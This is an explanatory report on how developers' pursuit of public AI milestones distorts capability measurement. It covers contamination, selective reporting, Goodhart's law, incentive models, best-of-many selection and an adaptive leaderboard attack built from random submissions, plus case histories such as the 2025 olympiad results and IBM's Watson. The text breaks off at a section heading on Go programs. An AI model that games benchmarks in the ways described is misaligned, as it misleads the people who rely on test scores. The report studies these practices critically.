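# How the pursuit of public AI milestones distorts the measurement of AI capability

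## What a public milestone is and what developers gain from one

A milestone in artificial intelligence (AI) is a publicly recognisable achievement by an AI system that its developer can announce, such as beating a champion, passing a hard exam, setting a record on a well-known test or solving a famous problem. For people outside the field, milestones are often the most visible sign of progress. They can bring a developer money, customers and prestige, which gives the developer a reason to aim at the achievement itself as well as the underlying ability. How much this distorts the measurement of AI is hard to say, partly because many milestones were real advances.

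The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a good example. The IMO is a yearly contest in which school students attempt six hard problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each, for up to 42 points. On 19 July, Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced on X that an unreleased OpenAI model had reached gold-medal level on that year's problems. OpenAI had not entered the contest and had run the test itself. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had entered. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), it waited to announce its result until the organisers had certified it, out of respect for the students. On 21 July it announced that it had scored 35 points, the same as OpenAI, for five of the six problems. Gregor Dolinar, the president of the IMO, confirmed that Google DeepMind had reached "the much-desired milestone".

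The 2025 result was real progress over the previous year's. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's systems had earned 28 points a year earlier, and had needed experts to translate the problems into a formal language and two to three days of computing. The 2025 system, a version of Google's Gemini model with a reasoning mode called Deep Think, read the official problem text and wrote its proofs in natural language within the time limit. Luong and Lockhart disclosed that Google had given this version extra training on problem-solving and theorem-proving, access to a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and "general hints and tips" for IMO problems. They also noted that the IMO checked the answers but did not validate the system, the process or the underlying model.

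Eleven days later, Google released Deep Think to subscribers of a plan that cost $249.99 a month, according to VentureBeat. Logan Kilpatrick, the product lead for Google AI Studio, first posted that the model "that won the IMO Gold Medal" was now available, then added a "quick correction" that subscribers were getting a faster variation of it. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, recorded both statements. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) reported that the released version performed at bronze level on the same IMO problems in internal evaluations, and that the gold-medal model takes hours to work through a complex problem.

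Readers can easily confuse a system's score with the ability they infer from it and with the system's usefulness in ordinary work. Here, one specially prepared version of Gemini scored 35 out of 42. The inferred ability would be something like general skill at mathematical proof, which six problems can only sample. Usefulness depends on the version that people can buy. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that the app version several times cited mathematical sources that did not exist or did not contain the stated results. Olympiad proofs rarely need citations, so a working mathematician could not have learned of this fault from even a perfect contest score.

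### Four kinds of milestone

Games are the oldest kind of public milestone. When a program plays a human champion at chess, Go or poker, everyone can agree on who won. It is harder to tell from a win what else the program can do, since the systems that beat people at Go and poker had, as Axios noted, trained specifically for those games.

People interpret scores on human exams, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or the bar exam, by what they indicate about human test-takers. A student who wins an IMO gold medal can nearly always do a great deal of other mathematics. People naturally assume the same of a machine, and they may be right, but the exam's designers only had to check this for humans.

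A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers build to compare AI systems. One example is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that the research company Epoch AI commissioned from expert mathematicians. Scores from many benchmarks go into leaderboards, which publicly rank models. Leaderboards can also be based on users' opinions. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one.

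Open problems are questions that no human has settled, such as the many that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. They have no known answer for an AI system to memorise, and a correct solution is new knowledge regardless of the system's other abilities. Outsiders often cannot see how many other problems the system tried and failed to solve.

### How a score and an ability come apart

A benchmark score can mislead if the test has low *construct validity*, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of a benchmark that is presented as a test of facts about the world but consists mostly of questions about the Western world. It also cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 language model benchmarks. More than half of these relied on a contested definition of what they were supposed to measure, or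 did not define it.

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a model's training data. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which OpenAI's GPT-4 inferred hidden answers from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, in 57% of cases. This is well above chance and suggests that the test was in its training data. *Overfitting to a benchmark* is a broader term for gains on a particular test that do not carry over to new tasks of the same kind. The paper points to models that have "superhuman" scores on question-answering leaderboards but often fail dramatically on unfamiliar inputs.

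Benchmarks also become less useful when leading systems score so high that the results no longer distinguish them. This is called *saturation*, and SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, reached it soon after its release. A *held-out test* keeps its questions from developers so that they cannot tune a system to them. The 2026 IMO was close to a held-out test. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026) reports that technology companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit answers by a deadline.

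A score also depends on *elicitation*, which is a developer's use of prompts, tools, computing time and repeated attempts to get the best performance from a model. Google's hints and hours of parallel reasoning are examples. It also depends on the *harness*, which is the software that gives a model tools, splits up tasks and selects among its attempts. The Deep Think app can run code and search the web, while OpenAI's model worked on the IMO problems without internet or tools. Scores from different harnesses may be weak evidence of which model is better.

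*Selective reporting* means publishing favourable results and withholding the rest, as when a company tests a model on twenty benchmarks and publishes only the eight on which it leads. The *denominator* is the number of problems or attempts from which the announced successes came. Everyone knows that the IMO has six problems, but a claim of ten solved open problems is hard to interpret without the denominator, because ten successes in twelve attempts are much stronger evidence of capability than ten in a thousand.

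A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer's safety framework or a law requires stronger safeguards. Google calls its thresholds "critical capability levels", and its post announcing that Deep Think was on sale mentions safety evaluations and planned mitigations for such levels. Developers rely on test results to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a misleading score can affect a developer's safety decisions as well as its reputation.

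### What the announcement is worth

Developers act as if reaching milestones is profitable. Wohnig and colleagues cite reports of companies spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to reach the top scores on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. It is harder to establish whether they earn the money back.

Investors react to AI releases, and the sharpest share-price movements have hit rivals and suppliers. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. It scored roughly level with OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests. Between 24 and 27 January, the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17.0% of its value. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which ranked third on a composite index of benchmarks. Within two days, shares fell 35.1% at Zhipu AI, which had previously made the highest-scoring openly downloadable model on that index.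 Moonshot itself was soon reportedly seeking a stock-market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion.

Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared the two episodes and warned against inferring cause and effect. Both occurred during an earnings season, and the Kimi K3 episode also overlapped with a wider fall in semiconductor shares and a re-escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. The DeepSeek episode is also weak evidence that test scores move share prices, because the scores had been public for days before prices moved. Market commentary attributed part of the fall to DeepSeek's claim of very cheap training, which threatened demand for chips. Kimi K3 is better evidence, since its release included no such claim and hurt its most direct competitors.

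Gains for the announcing company are smaller and just as hard to attribute. In March 2025 Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose more than 8% on the day it released a new reasoning model. Pan and Goh of Reuters reported that Alibaba described the model as on par with R1, while Jiang, in the *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba owns, reported the company's claim that it surpassed R1. But the Chinese government had pledged more support for AI the day before. Google's Gemini 3 came out on 18 November 2025 and quickly topped LMArena, as Fortune (2025) noted. Shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, had gained 3.1% the day before the launch, which The Daily Upside credited to news that Warren Buffett's company had bought a stake. They were flat on launch day and closed up another 3% the day after, at a record high. In The Nightly's *Google roars back*, bank economists attributed that last rise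 to "rave reviews", not specifically to the leaderboard position.

Larger samples help only a little. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, sorted listed firms by how closely their share prices move with the growth of AI use. Around releases by the leading developers, the most exposed firms beat the least exposed by 1.7% over five days, or by 0.9% after adjustment for standard risk factors, a result that just passes a lenient test of significance. This measures which firms benefit from AI in general, and it concerns releases rather than records. Terada, in *Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?*, found no statistically significant effect of ChatGPT's release on the big American technology firms. Synopticon Research's *Do Benchmark Breakthroughs Actually Matter?* (2026), an unsigned study of 392 benchmark records, addresses the right question.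 It concludes that records do not matter to markets, but its own results table lists statistically significant price movements, so it settles little.

The evidence on customers is better. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers buy access to AI models and can easily switch between them. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, matched weekly sales there with capability scores that they built from the tests of Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking organisation. In their model of demand, which allows for price, speed and the maker's identity, they estimate that the logarithm of a model's market share rises by 2.74 for each standard deviation of capability. A model one standard deviation ahead of an otherwise similar one would therefore have about fifteen times its share (e^2.74 ≈ 15). But a frontier model's revenue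 share halves within twelve weeks of its initial ramp-up, and newer rivals take about four fifths of what it loses, which gives developers in that market a strong reason to want another record soon.

These numbers do not isolate the effect of an announcement. A model with high scores may simply do the job better, in which case buyers are paying for its ability rather than its score. Buyers on OpenRouter also switch unusually easily, and large companies with negotiated contracts are absent from the data. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) combined OpenRouter data with figures from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They found that programmers buy models near the frontier, but people who use AI for translation or role-play mostly choose much weaker ones. Open-source models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark results but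 carried less than 30% of the traffic, so buyers evidently care about things that the benchmarks don't measure.

Companies use milestones to sell products. When Gemini reached gold-medal level at a university programming contest in September 2025, Breuer (2025) called the result a "milestone" on Google's blog and in the next paragraph pointed readers to the lightweight version already available to subscribers. It is unknown how many people subscribed because of the result.

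The evidence that milestones help developers attract recruits or win favour with governments is only anecdotal. Wei's post about the IMO mentioned that OpenAI employs many former participants, which can be read as a courtesy to the students or as a job advertisement. Jack Ma, the founder of the major AI developer Alibaba, attended a meeting with President Xi Jinping in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025), but the invitation may have had nothing to do with test scores. The French government publishes its own leaderboard, based on user preferences. *compar:IA* (2026) calls the leaderboard's positions "indicative rather than definitive", and it is unclear whether a high position wins a developer any favours.

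### Four things developers do to reach a milestone

The mildest way to pursue a milestone is to choose research goals for their publicity. A laboratory might assign staff to olympiad problems rather than bookkeeping because a gold medal makes the news. This deceives nobody, but it can influence a whole field. Branford and Kraft argue that the praise, citations and trust given to leaderboard winners shape what the research community tries to build.

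Tuning to a test means preparing a system for one particular test. Google did this openly when it gave its system tips for IMO problems, much as a coach would help a human contestant. Tuning does more harm when it replaces the ability the test is meant to measure. Branford and Kraft report a suspicion that developers score well on SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark, by choosing training examples that closely resemble the test items, which works much like memorising them.

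Selective reporting can create a false overall picture even when each published number is accurate. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Taken together, the scores would have described a model that nobody could download.

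Cheating means deliberately breaking a test's rules, for instance by training on the answers. It is the only one of these four behaviours that is plain misconduct, but it is very hard to prove from outside, because modern training data are so vast that test questions also slip in by accident and inflate scores in the same way. Wohnig and colleagues repeat an unproven allegation that Llama 4 gained from paraphrased test questions planted in its training data. In another case, OpenAI helped to pay for FrontierMath, and it and Epoch AI kept the funding secret until OpenAI announced that its o3 model had set a record on the benchmark. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Branford and Kraft regard this as gaming of the system. They document a hidden conflict of interest, which is bad in itself, but offer no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems.

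The boundaries are also less firm than these labels suggest. Wohnig and colleagues observe that AI testing has no proctors or appeals, and that teams can often fine-tune on test sets, submit as many times as they like or pick their best results without breaking any accepted norm.

### The case for public targets

Public targets can still be useful because they give researchers in many places the same problem to work on and let them see whose method did better. Wohnig and colleagues criticise present benchmarks but credit public leaderboards with "spurring significant breakthroughs". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) raises the worry that developers optimise for the ranking and neglect real use. Arena, the company that runs LMArena, replies that any sizeable rise in its scores has to come from substantial improvements to the model. Arena has an obvious interest in that answer, but it could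 well be right about many of the models it ranks.

Results from the IMO also support the optimists. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that the Chinese company RedNote announced the first perfect score by an AI model in July 2026. Huawei also announced a perfect score, and InternetUA relays a claim by the American investor Deedy Das that four more models, each from a different developer, scored 42 out of 42 when he gave them the questions. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well. Das's figures come from a LinkedIn post and deserve some caution, but if they are even roughly right, the gold medals of 2025 were an early sign of an ability that soon became common, not a product of Google's special preparation.

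A public target also lets outsiders check a developer's claim, if the developer allows it. The IMO sets new problems every year, and its coordinators marked Google's answers by the criteria they use for students. Google posted the solutions online, where any mathematician could look for a gap. OpenAI reported the same score, 35 points, but had arranged its own evaluation, so on the day of the announcements readers had slightly less reason to trust its result than Google's.

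## Theoretical models of how a publicised target distorts measurement

A developer that profits from a high score can raise it by improving the ability the test is meant to measure, or by easier methods that leave that ability unchanged. Economists and statisticians have built models of this problem, many of them for schools, sales teams and programming competitions. The models help predict the direction in which a reward will distort a measurement and what traces the distortion should leave. They do not give the size of the distortion, which depends on quantities such as the noise in a particular test.

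### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. People usually shorten this observation, now called Goodhart's law, to the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the saying combines. Each involves a goal and a measurable proxy for it.

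*Regressional* Goodhart happens even when nobody games the test. If a score is ability plus random error, choosing the highest score also selects for lucky errors. Suppose true ability varies among models with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the test's error has a standard deviation of 5. A model that scores 20 points above average has an expected ability only 16 points above average (20 × 100/125). *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of AI agents, compares this to picking basketball players by height alone. It calls this variant the easiest to deal with, because anyone who knows the size of the error can correct for it with Bayes' rule, as in the calculation above.

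*Extremal* Goodhart happens when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. AI models that do better on olympiad problems may generally do better at research mathematics too, but that is weak evidence about a model whose developer has trained it on olympiad problems far more heavily than anyone had before. This variant is harder to foresee because the proxy may work well right up to the point where it fails.

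*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone changes the score without affecting the goal. A teacher who drills pupils in test technique will raise their marks on two different tests, but marks on one will then predict marks on the other less well. In the crudest case, the teacher alters the marks.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party with aims of its own. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras. AI developers are in the breeders' position, though most presumably also want a capable model, as the public does.

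Pushing a measure too hard can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal takes extreme values. Harm is more likely if the gap has a long tail, meaning that very large gaps are not especially rare. That tail seems hard to estimate in advance for an AI benchmark, because no model has yet reached the most extreme scores.

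The four mechanisms should produce different patterns in the data. Regressional error makes top scorers do less well on a second test, regardless of who built them. Causal and adversarial effects make scores on a famous test rise faster than scores on obscure tests of the same ability, particularly for the developers with the most to gain from publicity. Extremal effects should weaken the link between scores and practical usefulness among the highest scorers, but not among lower ones.

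### Effort moves to the measured task

In the 1980s and 1990s Americans argued over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder, while opponents feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills covered by the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built a model in which both sides could be right. An "agent" divides effort among several tasks, and a "principal" can reward only measurable results. The agent does some work without any bonus, because people enjoy work up to a point.

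A small example shows how this might apply to AI. A developer splits its effort between a famous benchmark (e₁) and the reliability of its model in everyday use (e₂), which nobody measures. Each unit of effort on either task earns 6 from ordinary sales, and each unit of benchmark effort also earns a publicity reward, r. The total cost of effort is ½e₁² + ½e₂² + ½e₁e₂. The last term makes each task more expensive the more the developer does of the other, as happens when both need the same engineers. The developer does best when one more unit of each task earns exactly what it costs:

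6 + r = e₁ + ½e₂

6 = e₂ + ½e₁

Solving these gives e₁ = 4 + 4r/3 and e₂ = 4 − 2r/3.

| Publicity reward (r) | Benchmark effort | Reliability effort | Value to users if both count equally | Value to users if reliability counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Anyone who watches only the benchmark sees steady progress down the table, but users may be better or worse off. With these numbers, publicity hurts users if one unit of reliability is worth more than twice as much to them as one unit of benchmark skill. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula gives the same threshold. The best reward for the measured task has the same sign as B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂), where B₁ and B₂ are the marginal values of the measured and unmeasured tasks, and C₁₂/C₂₂, here ½, reflects how strongly the tasks compete.

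In the extreme case, the two tasks are perfect substitutes, and the agent only chooses how to divide hours between them. Any reward for the measured task then leads the agent to put no effort into the unmeasured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a fixed wage is best if the unmeasured task is also essential. They used this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and a finishing date is easy to check. With a bonus, the builder would neglect courtesy and attention to detail.

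The result reverses if the tasks help each other. C₁₂ is then negative, and a reward for the measured task also increases effort on the unmeasured one. This could well be true of some AI milestones. If training a model on hard mathematics also makes it better at planning and programming, publicity for mathematics helps improve those abilities too. Much of the disagreement about milestones is about the sign of C₁₂, which theory does not determine.

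Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), also describes a version with outright manipulation. The measured result is the sum of real work and manipulation, but only the real work has value. A stronger reward increases both, so the principal also pays for manipulation. His examples include Wells Fargo, where some branch managers met their sales targets by opening accounts without customers' knowledge, and Atlanta's public school system, where an investigation found cheating on a 2009 test in 44 of 56 schools.

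Holmström often advises weakening the reward for whatever is easy to measure. This is difficult to apply to AI, where the "principal" is a crowd of investors, customers and journalists with no shared contract to revise. Customers also learn how reliable a model is by using it, so developers are later rewarded for the unmeasured task of making it reliable. That should make the distortion smaller than in the table, at least for faults that customers can notice.

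The model predicts that scores on a test will climb faster after it becomes famous than scores on comparable tests that stay obscure. If the tasks compete for resources, qualities that nobody publishes scores for should stagnate or get worse.

### The best of several tries

A developer can also raise its published score without improving anything, by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Suppose ten versions are equally skilled and each measured score equals this skill plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The highest of the ten scores will be 1.54σ above the true skill on average. Most of the gain comes from the first few versions, as the average is 0.56σ for two versions, about 2.0σ for 27 (the number Meta tested privately before it released Llama 4) and about 2.25σ for 50.

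Converting this to rating points requires a value for σ. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes an experiment in which researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, to LMArena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of roughly ±21 points. If these are 95% margins, σ is about 11 points. The best of ten identical versions would then gain about 17 points, and the best of 27 about 22. On the usual Elo scale, a 22-point lead means that users prefer the higher-rated model in about 53% of direct comparisons. Few people would notice that difference in use, but even a smaller one can change a ranking, since four other models stood between the two identical copies, which were 17 points apart.

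The same researchers' simulations produced much larger gains, but the reported figures are inconsistent. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and another about 50 points from twenty. Under the formula above, these gains would require a σ of about 65 and 27 respectively. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note, objects that the simulated gain depends entirely on the variance the researchers assumed. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a σ of about 5. It adds that the effect shrinks to zero as new users vote. LMArena has an interest in a low figure, but its reasoning is correct for identical versions, because new votes do not repeat the chance errors that raised the selected version's score.

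In practice, the versions usually differ in skill. Two variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1097 and 1059 in the same experiment. When skill varies, part of the top-scoring version's lead is real and will remain however many new votes are collected. If true differences and random error both have a standard deviation of 11 points, the top scorer among ten versions will appear about 24 points above the average version, and about half of that lead will be real. The developer has then found a version that LMArena's users prefer, although it may be no better at anything else.

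The same arithmetic applies across developers, even if each submits a single model. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, call this the winner's curse, a term from the study of auctions. The top score on a crowded leaderboard is probably too high, because it probably reflects luck as well as ability. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

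To estimate the bias, Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and recorded how much higher the winner scored on the sample than on the full benchmark. They then scaled this excess to the benchmark's actual size. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks, two systems shared the lead at 79.2%, a score inflated by an estimated 0.9 percentage points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Some of those seven rises may have been genuine improvements, but the scores alone are poor evidence that they were.

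Xu and colleagues also checked their correction by choosing winners on one half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. It accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, so contamination and selective reporting could inflate the score further.

If this account is right, record-holders should lose some of their lead on new tasks, and such a loss is not evidence of cheating. The loss should be larger on short tests than on long ones, and larger when the developer tried many versions.

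### Using one test again and again

A developer can do better on a test by using each score to guide its next attempt. Statisticians call the result adaptive overfitting. It can happen even on a held-out test, because every reported score reveals a little about the hidden answers.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates an attack that raises a leaderboard score without any skill at the task. For example, a test might have 4,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers and a leaderboard that reports every score. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, about half of which score above 50% by luck. The attacker keeps those and submits their majority vote on each question as the final entry. By a rough calculation, 1,000 random submissions would raise the final entry's leaderboard score to about 61%, while its expected score on new questions would still be 50%. The potential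 inflation grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions.

Under Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, the organiser reports a team's new score only if it beats the team's best so far by a set margin. Otherwise the team sees its old score again. If the margin is one point and the team's best is 80, a submission that scores 80.6 leaves the displayed score at 80, while one that scores 81.3 raises it to 81, rounded to the nearest point. The team therefore learns almost nothing from small lucky gains. The displayed score can also rise only a limited number of times before it reaches the maximum, which limits the total information the team can get about the test data.

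The maximum error under the Ladder grows with the cube root of log(k)/n. Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies an ordinary leaderboard's potential inflation by 10, but the Ladder's error bound by only about 1.4. Blum and Hardt also proved that no rule can bring the worst-case error below the order of √(log(k)/n), so some inflation is unavoidable. They offered a second version that sets the margin automatically, with a statistical test of whether the new submission beats the old one.

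These are worst cases, and real competitors may do far less damage. Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, in which 200 teams tried to predict the quality of photographs. They found little overfitting, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard. This is probably because sensible competitors ignore tiny gains. A team that uses the leaderboard only to check whether its new entry is clearly better is in effect following the Ladder's rule.

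The protection weakens if one competitor can use several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) proves that the amount of test data needed to keep the error within a given limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If a developer had ten accounts, the test would have to be about ten times as large to keep the error within the same limit.

A bigger difficulty for AI is that many benchmarks have public questions and answers. The Ladder can help only where an organiser keeps the answers private and controls the feedback.

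If adaptive overfitting has occurred, systems should score higher on the old questions than on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. The gap should widen the more often developers have used the old questions to guide their work. It should be small if they mostly used them for an occasional check, as the Kaggle teams seem to have done. Re-tests on new problems can measure the gap directly.

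### A benchmark as a stock that runs down

A benchmark can lose its value over time even if its questions never change. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat a benchmark's validity as a stock, like machinery that wears out and needs replacing. Their starting point is the equation

score = quality + bias + noise/validity

Quality is the model's true ability. Bias is any systematic gap between score and ability, such as one caused by contamination or tuning. Validity is a positive number that reflects how well the questions distinguish leading models. When validity halves, the random part of the score doubles.

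Suppose that two models truly differ by 3 points, that there is no bias, and that the random part of each score has a standard deviation of 2 points. The better model will score higher about 86% of the time. If validity halves, this falls to about 70%, although the leaderboard looks just as precise.

A test's validity is the sum of what its questions contribute. A question contributes most when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best current models, and little when all of them solve it or all of them fail. It also contributes less if it has leaked into training data or if developers have tuned their models to its format. If every leading model can solve 60 of a test's 100 questions, and half of the other 40 have leaked completely, about 20 useful questions remain. Each period the test loses a fraction of its validity, and it loses more when models improve quickly or developers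 have seen more of the questions. The owner can restore validity by adding new questions, but these must be harder than the old ones, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing a question rises ever more steeply with its difficulty.

They conclude that benchmark producers will invest too little in this upkeep, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose one more unit of validity is worth 12 − B to society and costs B to produce, where B is the present level. The best level for society is then 6, but a producer who captures only half of the benefit will stop at 4. This is the usual public-good problem, and it plausibly applies to a benchmark that anyone can use for free.

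Their other result concerns what they call capture. Developers that benefit from high scores also benefit from influence over what a benchmark contains. For example, a model that scores 90 in mathematics and 70 in coding averages 80 on a benchmark that weights the two equally. If its developer persuades the organisers to raise the weight of mathematics to 60%, the average rises to 82 with no change to the model. The incentive to seek influence grows with the rewards attached to the score and with the organisers' openness to influence. In practice, a developer would more likely influence which questions are included, or when the organisers retire a test, than the weights.

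Most of these conclusions follow quickly from the assumptions. Esposito and Zhang assume that tuning reduces validity and that producers capture only part of the benefit, so their model is more useful for organising the problem than as evidence that the problem is serious. It also explains little about bias, since the central proof holds bias fixed while noise increases. Bias may matter more when developers chase a publicised target.

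The paper's data support only the assumption about cost. They cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, and come from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI systems. Workers on the hardest quarter of tasks earned a pay premium about 28 percentage points higher than workers on the easiest quarter. That fits the idea that hard questions are expensive to write, but micro1 sells the expertise that the paper describes as scarce and undervalued, so independent wage data would be more convincing.

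The theoretical model makes three testable predictions. As a benchmark ages, its ranking of the leading AI models should agree less with their ranking on newer tests of the same ability. Each useful new question should cost more to produce. Benchmarks that a developer funds or helps to design should favour areas where that developer's models are already strong.

### When silence reveals a failure

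Economic theory on voluntary disclosure suggests that selective reporting should sometimes fail to hide poor results. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose that every developer has tested its model, that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that each developer can either publish its true score or stay silent. If readers assume that silent developers are average, everyone with a score above 50 will publish. Those still silent then average 25, so everyone above 25 has a reason to publish too. This continues until only the very worst stay silent, and readers can safely treat silence as evidence of a very low score.

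This unravelling happens only if readers know that a developer has a result to hide. In 1985 Ronald Dye analysed what happens when they cannot be sure. If readers think there is an even chance that a developer took the test, the unravelling stops at a score of about 41. Developers who scored less than that stay silent. Readers cannot tell them apart from developers who never took the test, so they rate both groups at about 41. If readers are 90% sure that a developer took the test, the cut-off falls to about 24.

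AI developers can often withhold results without being noticed, because nobody outside a company knows how many private versions it tested, how many benchmarks it ran or how many open problems its model attempted. There are hundreds of benchmarks, so leaving one out of an announcement does not look suspicious. A developer can also choose among several accurate scores for the same model by changing the harness or the amount of elicitation. Some readers do not think about missing results at all, so withholding results from them does the developer no harm.

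A missing result should therefore be most informative when everybody expects the developer to run the test. If a leading company released a new model without a result on the standard coding benchmark, people would be suspicious, probably with good reason. Independent testers could check for selective reporting by running the omitted benchmarks themselves. If developers report selectively, their models should do worse, relative to rivals, on the omitted tests than on the published ones.

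## Milestones in games and human exams

The theoretical models predict that developers will concentrate on what the public can see, and that some of their success will not carry over to anything else. Games and human exams are good tests of this because the oldest cases can be followed over almost thirty years. What a milestone shows about capability depends largely on the conditions the two sides agreed beforehand and on how well the claim held up once others could test it.

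### Deep Blue and Watson

Computer scientists had wanted a machine to beat the world chess champion since the 1950s. IBM took up the goal in 1989, and its computer Deep Blue lost a first match to the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996. For the rematch in New York in May 1997, the two sides agreed on six games at normal tournament speed, with $700,000 for the winner and $400,000 for the loser. IBM's engineers could adjust the program between games. Grandmasters helped them, and they could study all of Kasparov's published games, while he had seen none of the improved machine's games.

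Deep Blue won two games against Kasparov, lost one and drew three, and newspapers around the world reported that a machine had overtaken the best human player. The score was weak evidence for that claim, because two equally strong players each have an even chance of winning at least two of three decisive games. Kasparov also resigned the second game in a position that analysts later found he could have drawn. He suspected that a human had helped the machine and asked for its logs, which IBM eventually published. Nobody has found evidence of cheating. But IBM declined another match and retired Deep Blue, so nobody could collect a larger sample.

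The headlines soon proved right. In 2006 Deep Fritz, a commercial program on an ordinary desktop computer, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2. Little of Deep Blue was useful for other problems. Its builders explain in *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2002) that it relied on 480 chips designed for chess and a scoring function with about 8,000 chess features.

IBM then chose *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz with clues full of puns and allusions, as its next public contest. Its system, Watson, played two games against the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, broadcast in February 2011. Under the agreed rules, Watson had no internet connection and had to press a physical buzzer. It received each clue as text, and the producers left out clues with pictures or sound. Contestants could buzz only after a signal, and Watson reacted to it faster and more consistently than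 a human can. Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter, but some of that margin came from its faster reactions.

The day after the last broadcast, IBM announced a partnership to bring Watson into health care. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas began building a treatment adviser on Watson in 2012. University auditors later found that the project had cost about $62 million in payments to outside firms, and that doctors were not using the system to treat patients. The auditors criticised the contracts and expressly gave no opinion on the technology. Part of the trouble was that the hospital had changed its medical records system and nobody had connected the adviser to the new one.

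The evidence about a sister product, Watson for Oncology, is more direct. Ross and Swetlitz (2018), reporters at the medical news site STAT, obtained internal IBM documents for *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments*. According to the documents, the bad recommendations came from training Watson on a small number of invented patients instead of real ones. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business.

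The quiz had not tested anything like this work. A *Jeopardy!* clue has one short correct response, and IBM could practise on many thousands of old clues. Doctors often disagree about the best treatment for a cancer patient, and may not learn for years whether they were right. The medical products also had less in common with the system that won the quiz than the Watson name suggested, so their failure doesn't show that the system was bad at quizzes. But the name probably helped to sell them, and its fame came from skill at a quiz.

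### AlphaGo, AlphaZero and the attacks on KataGo

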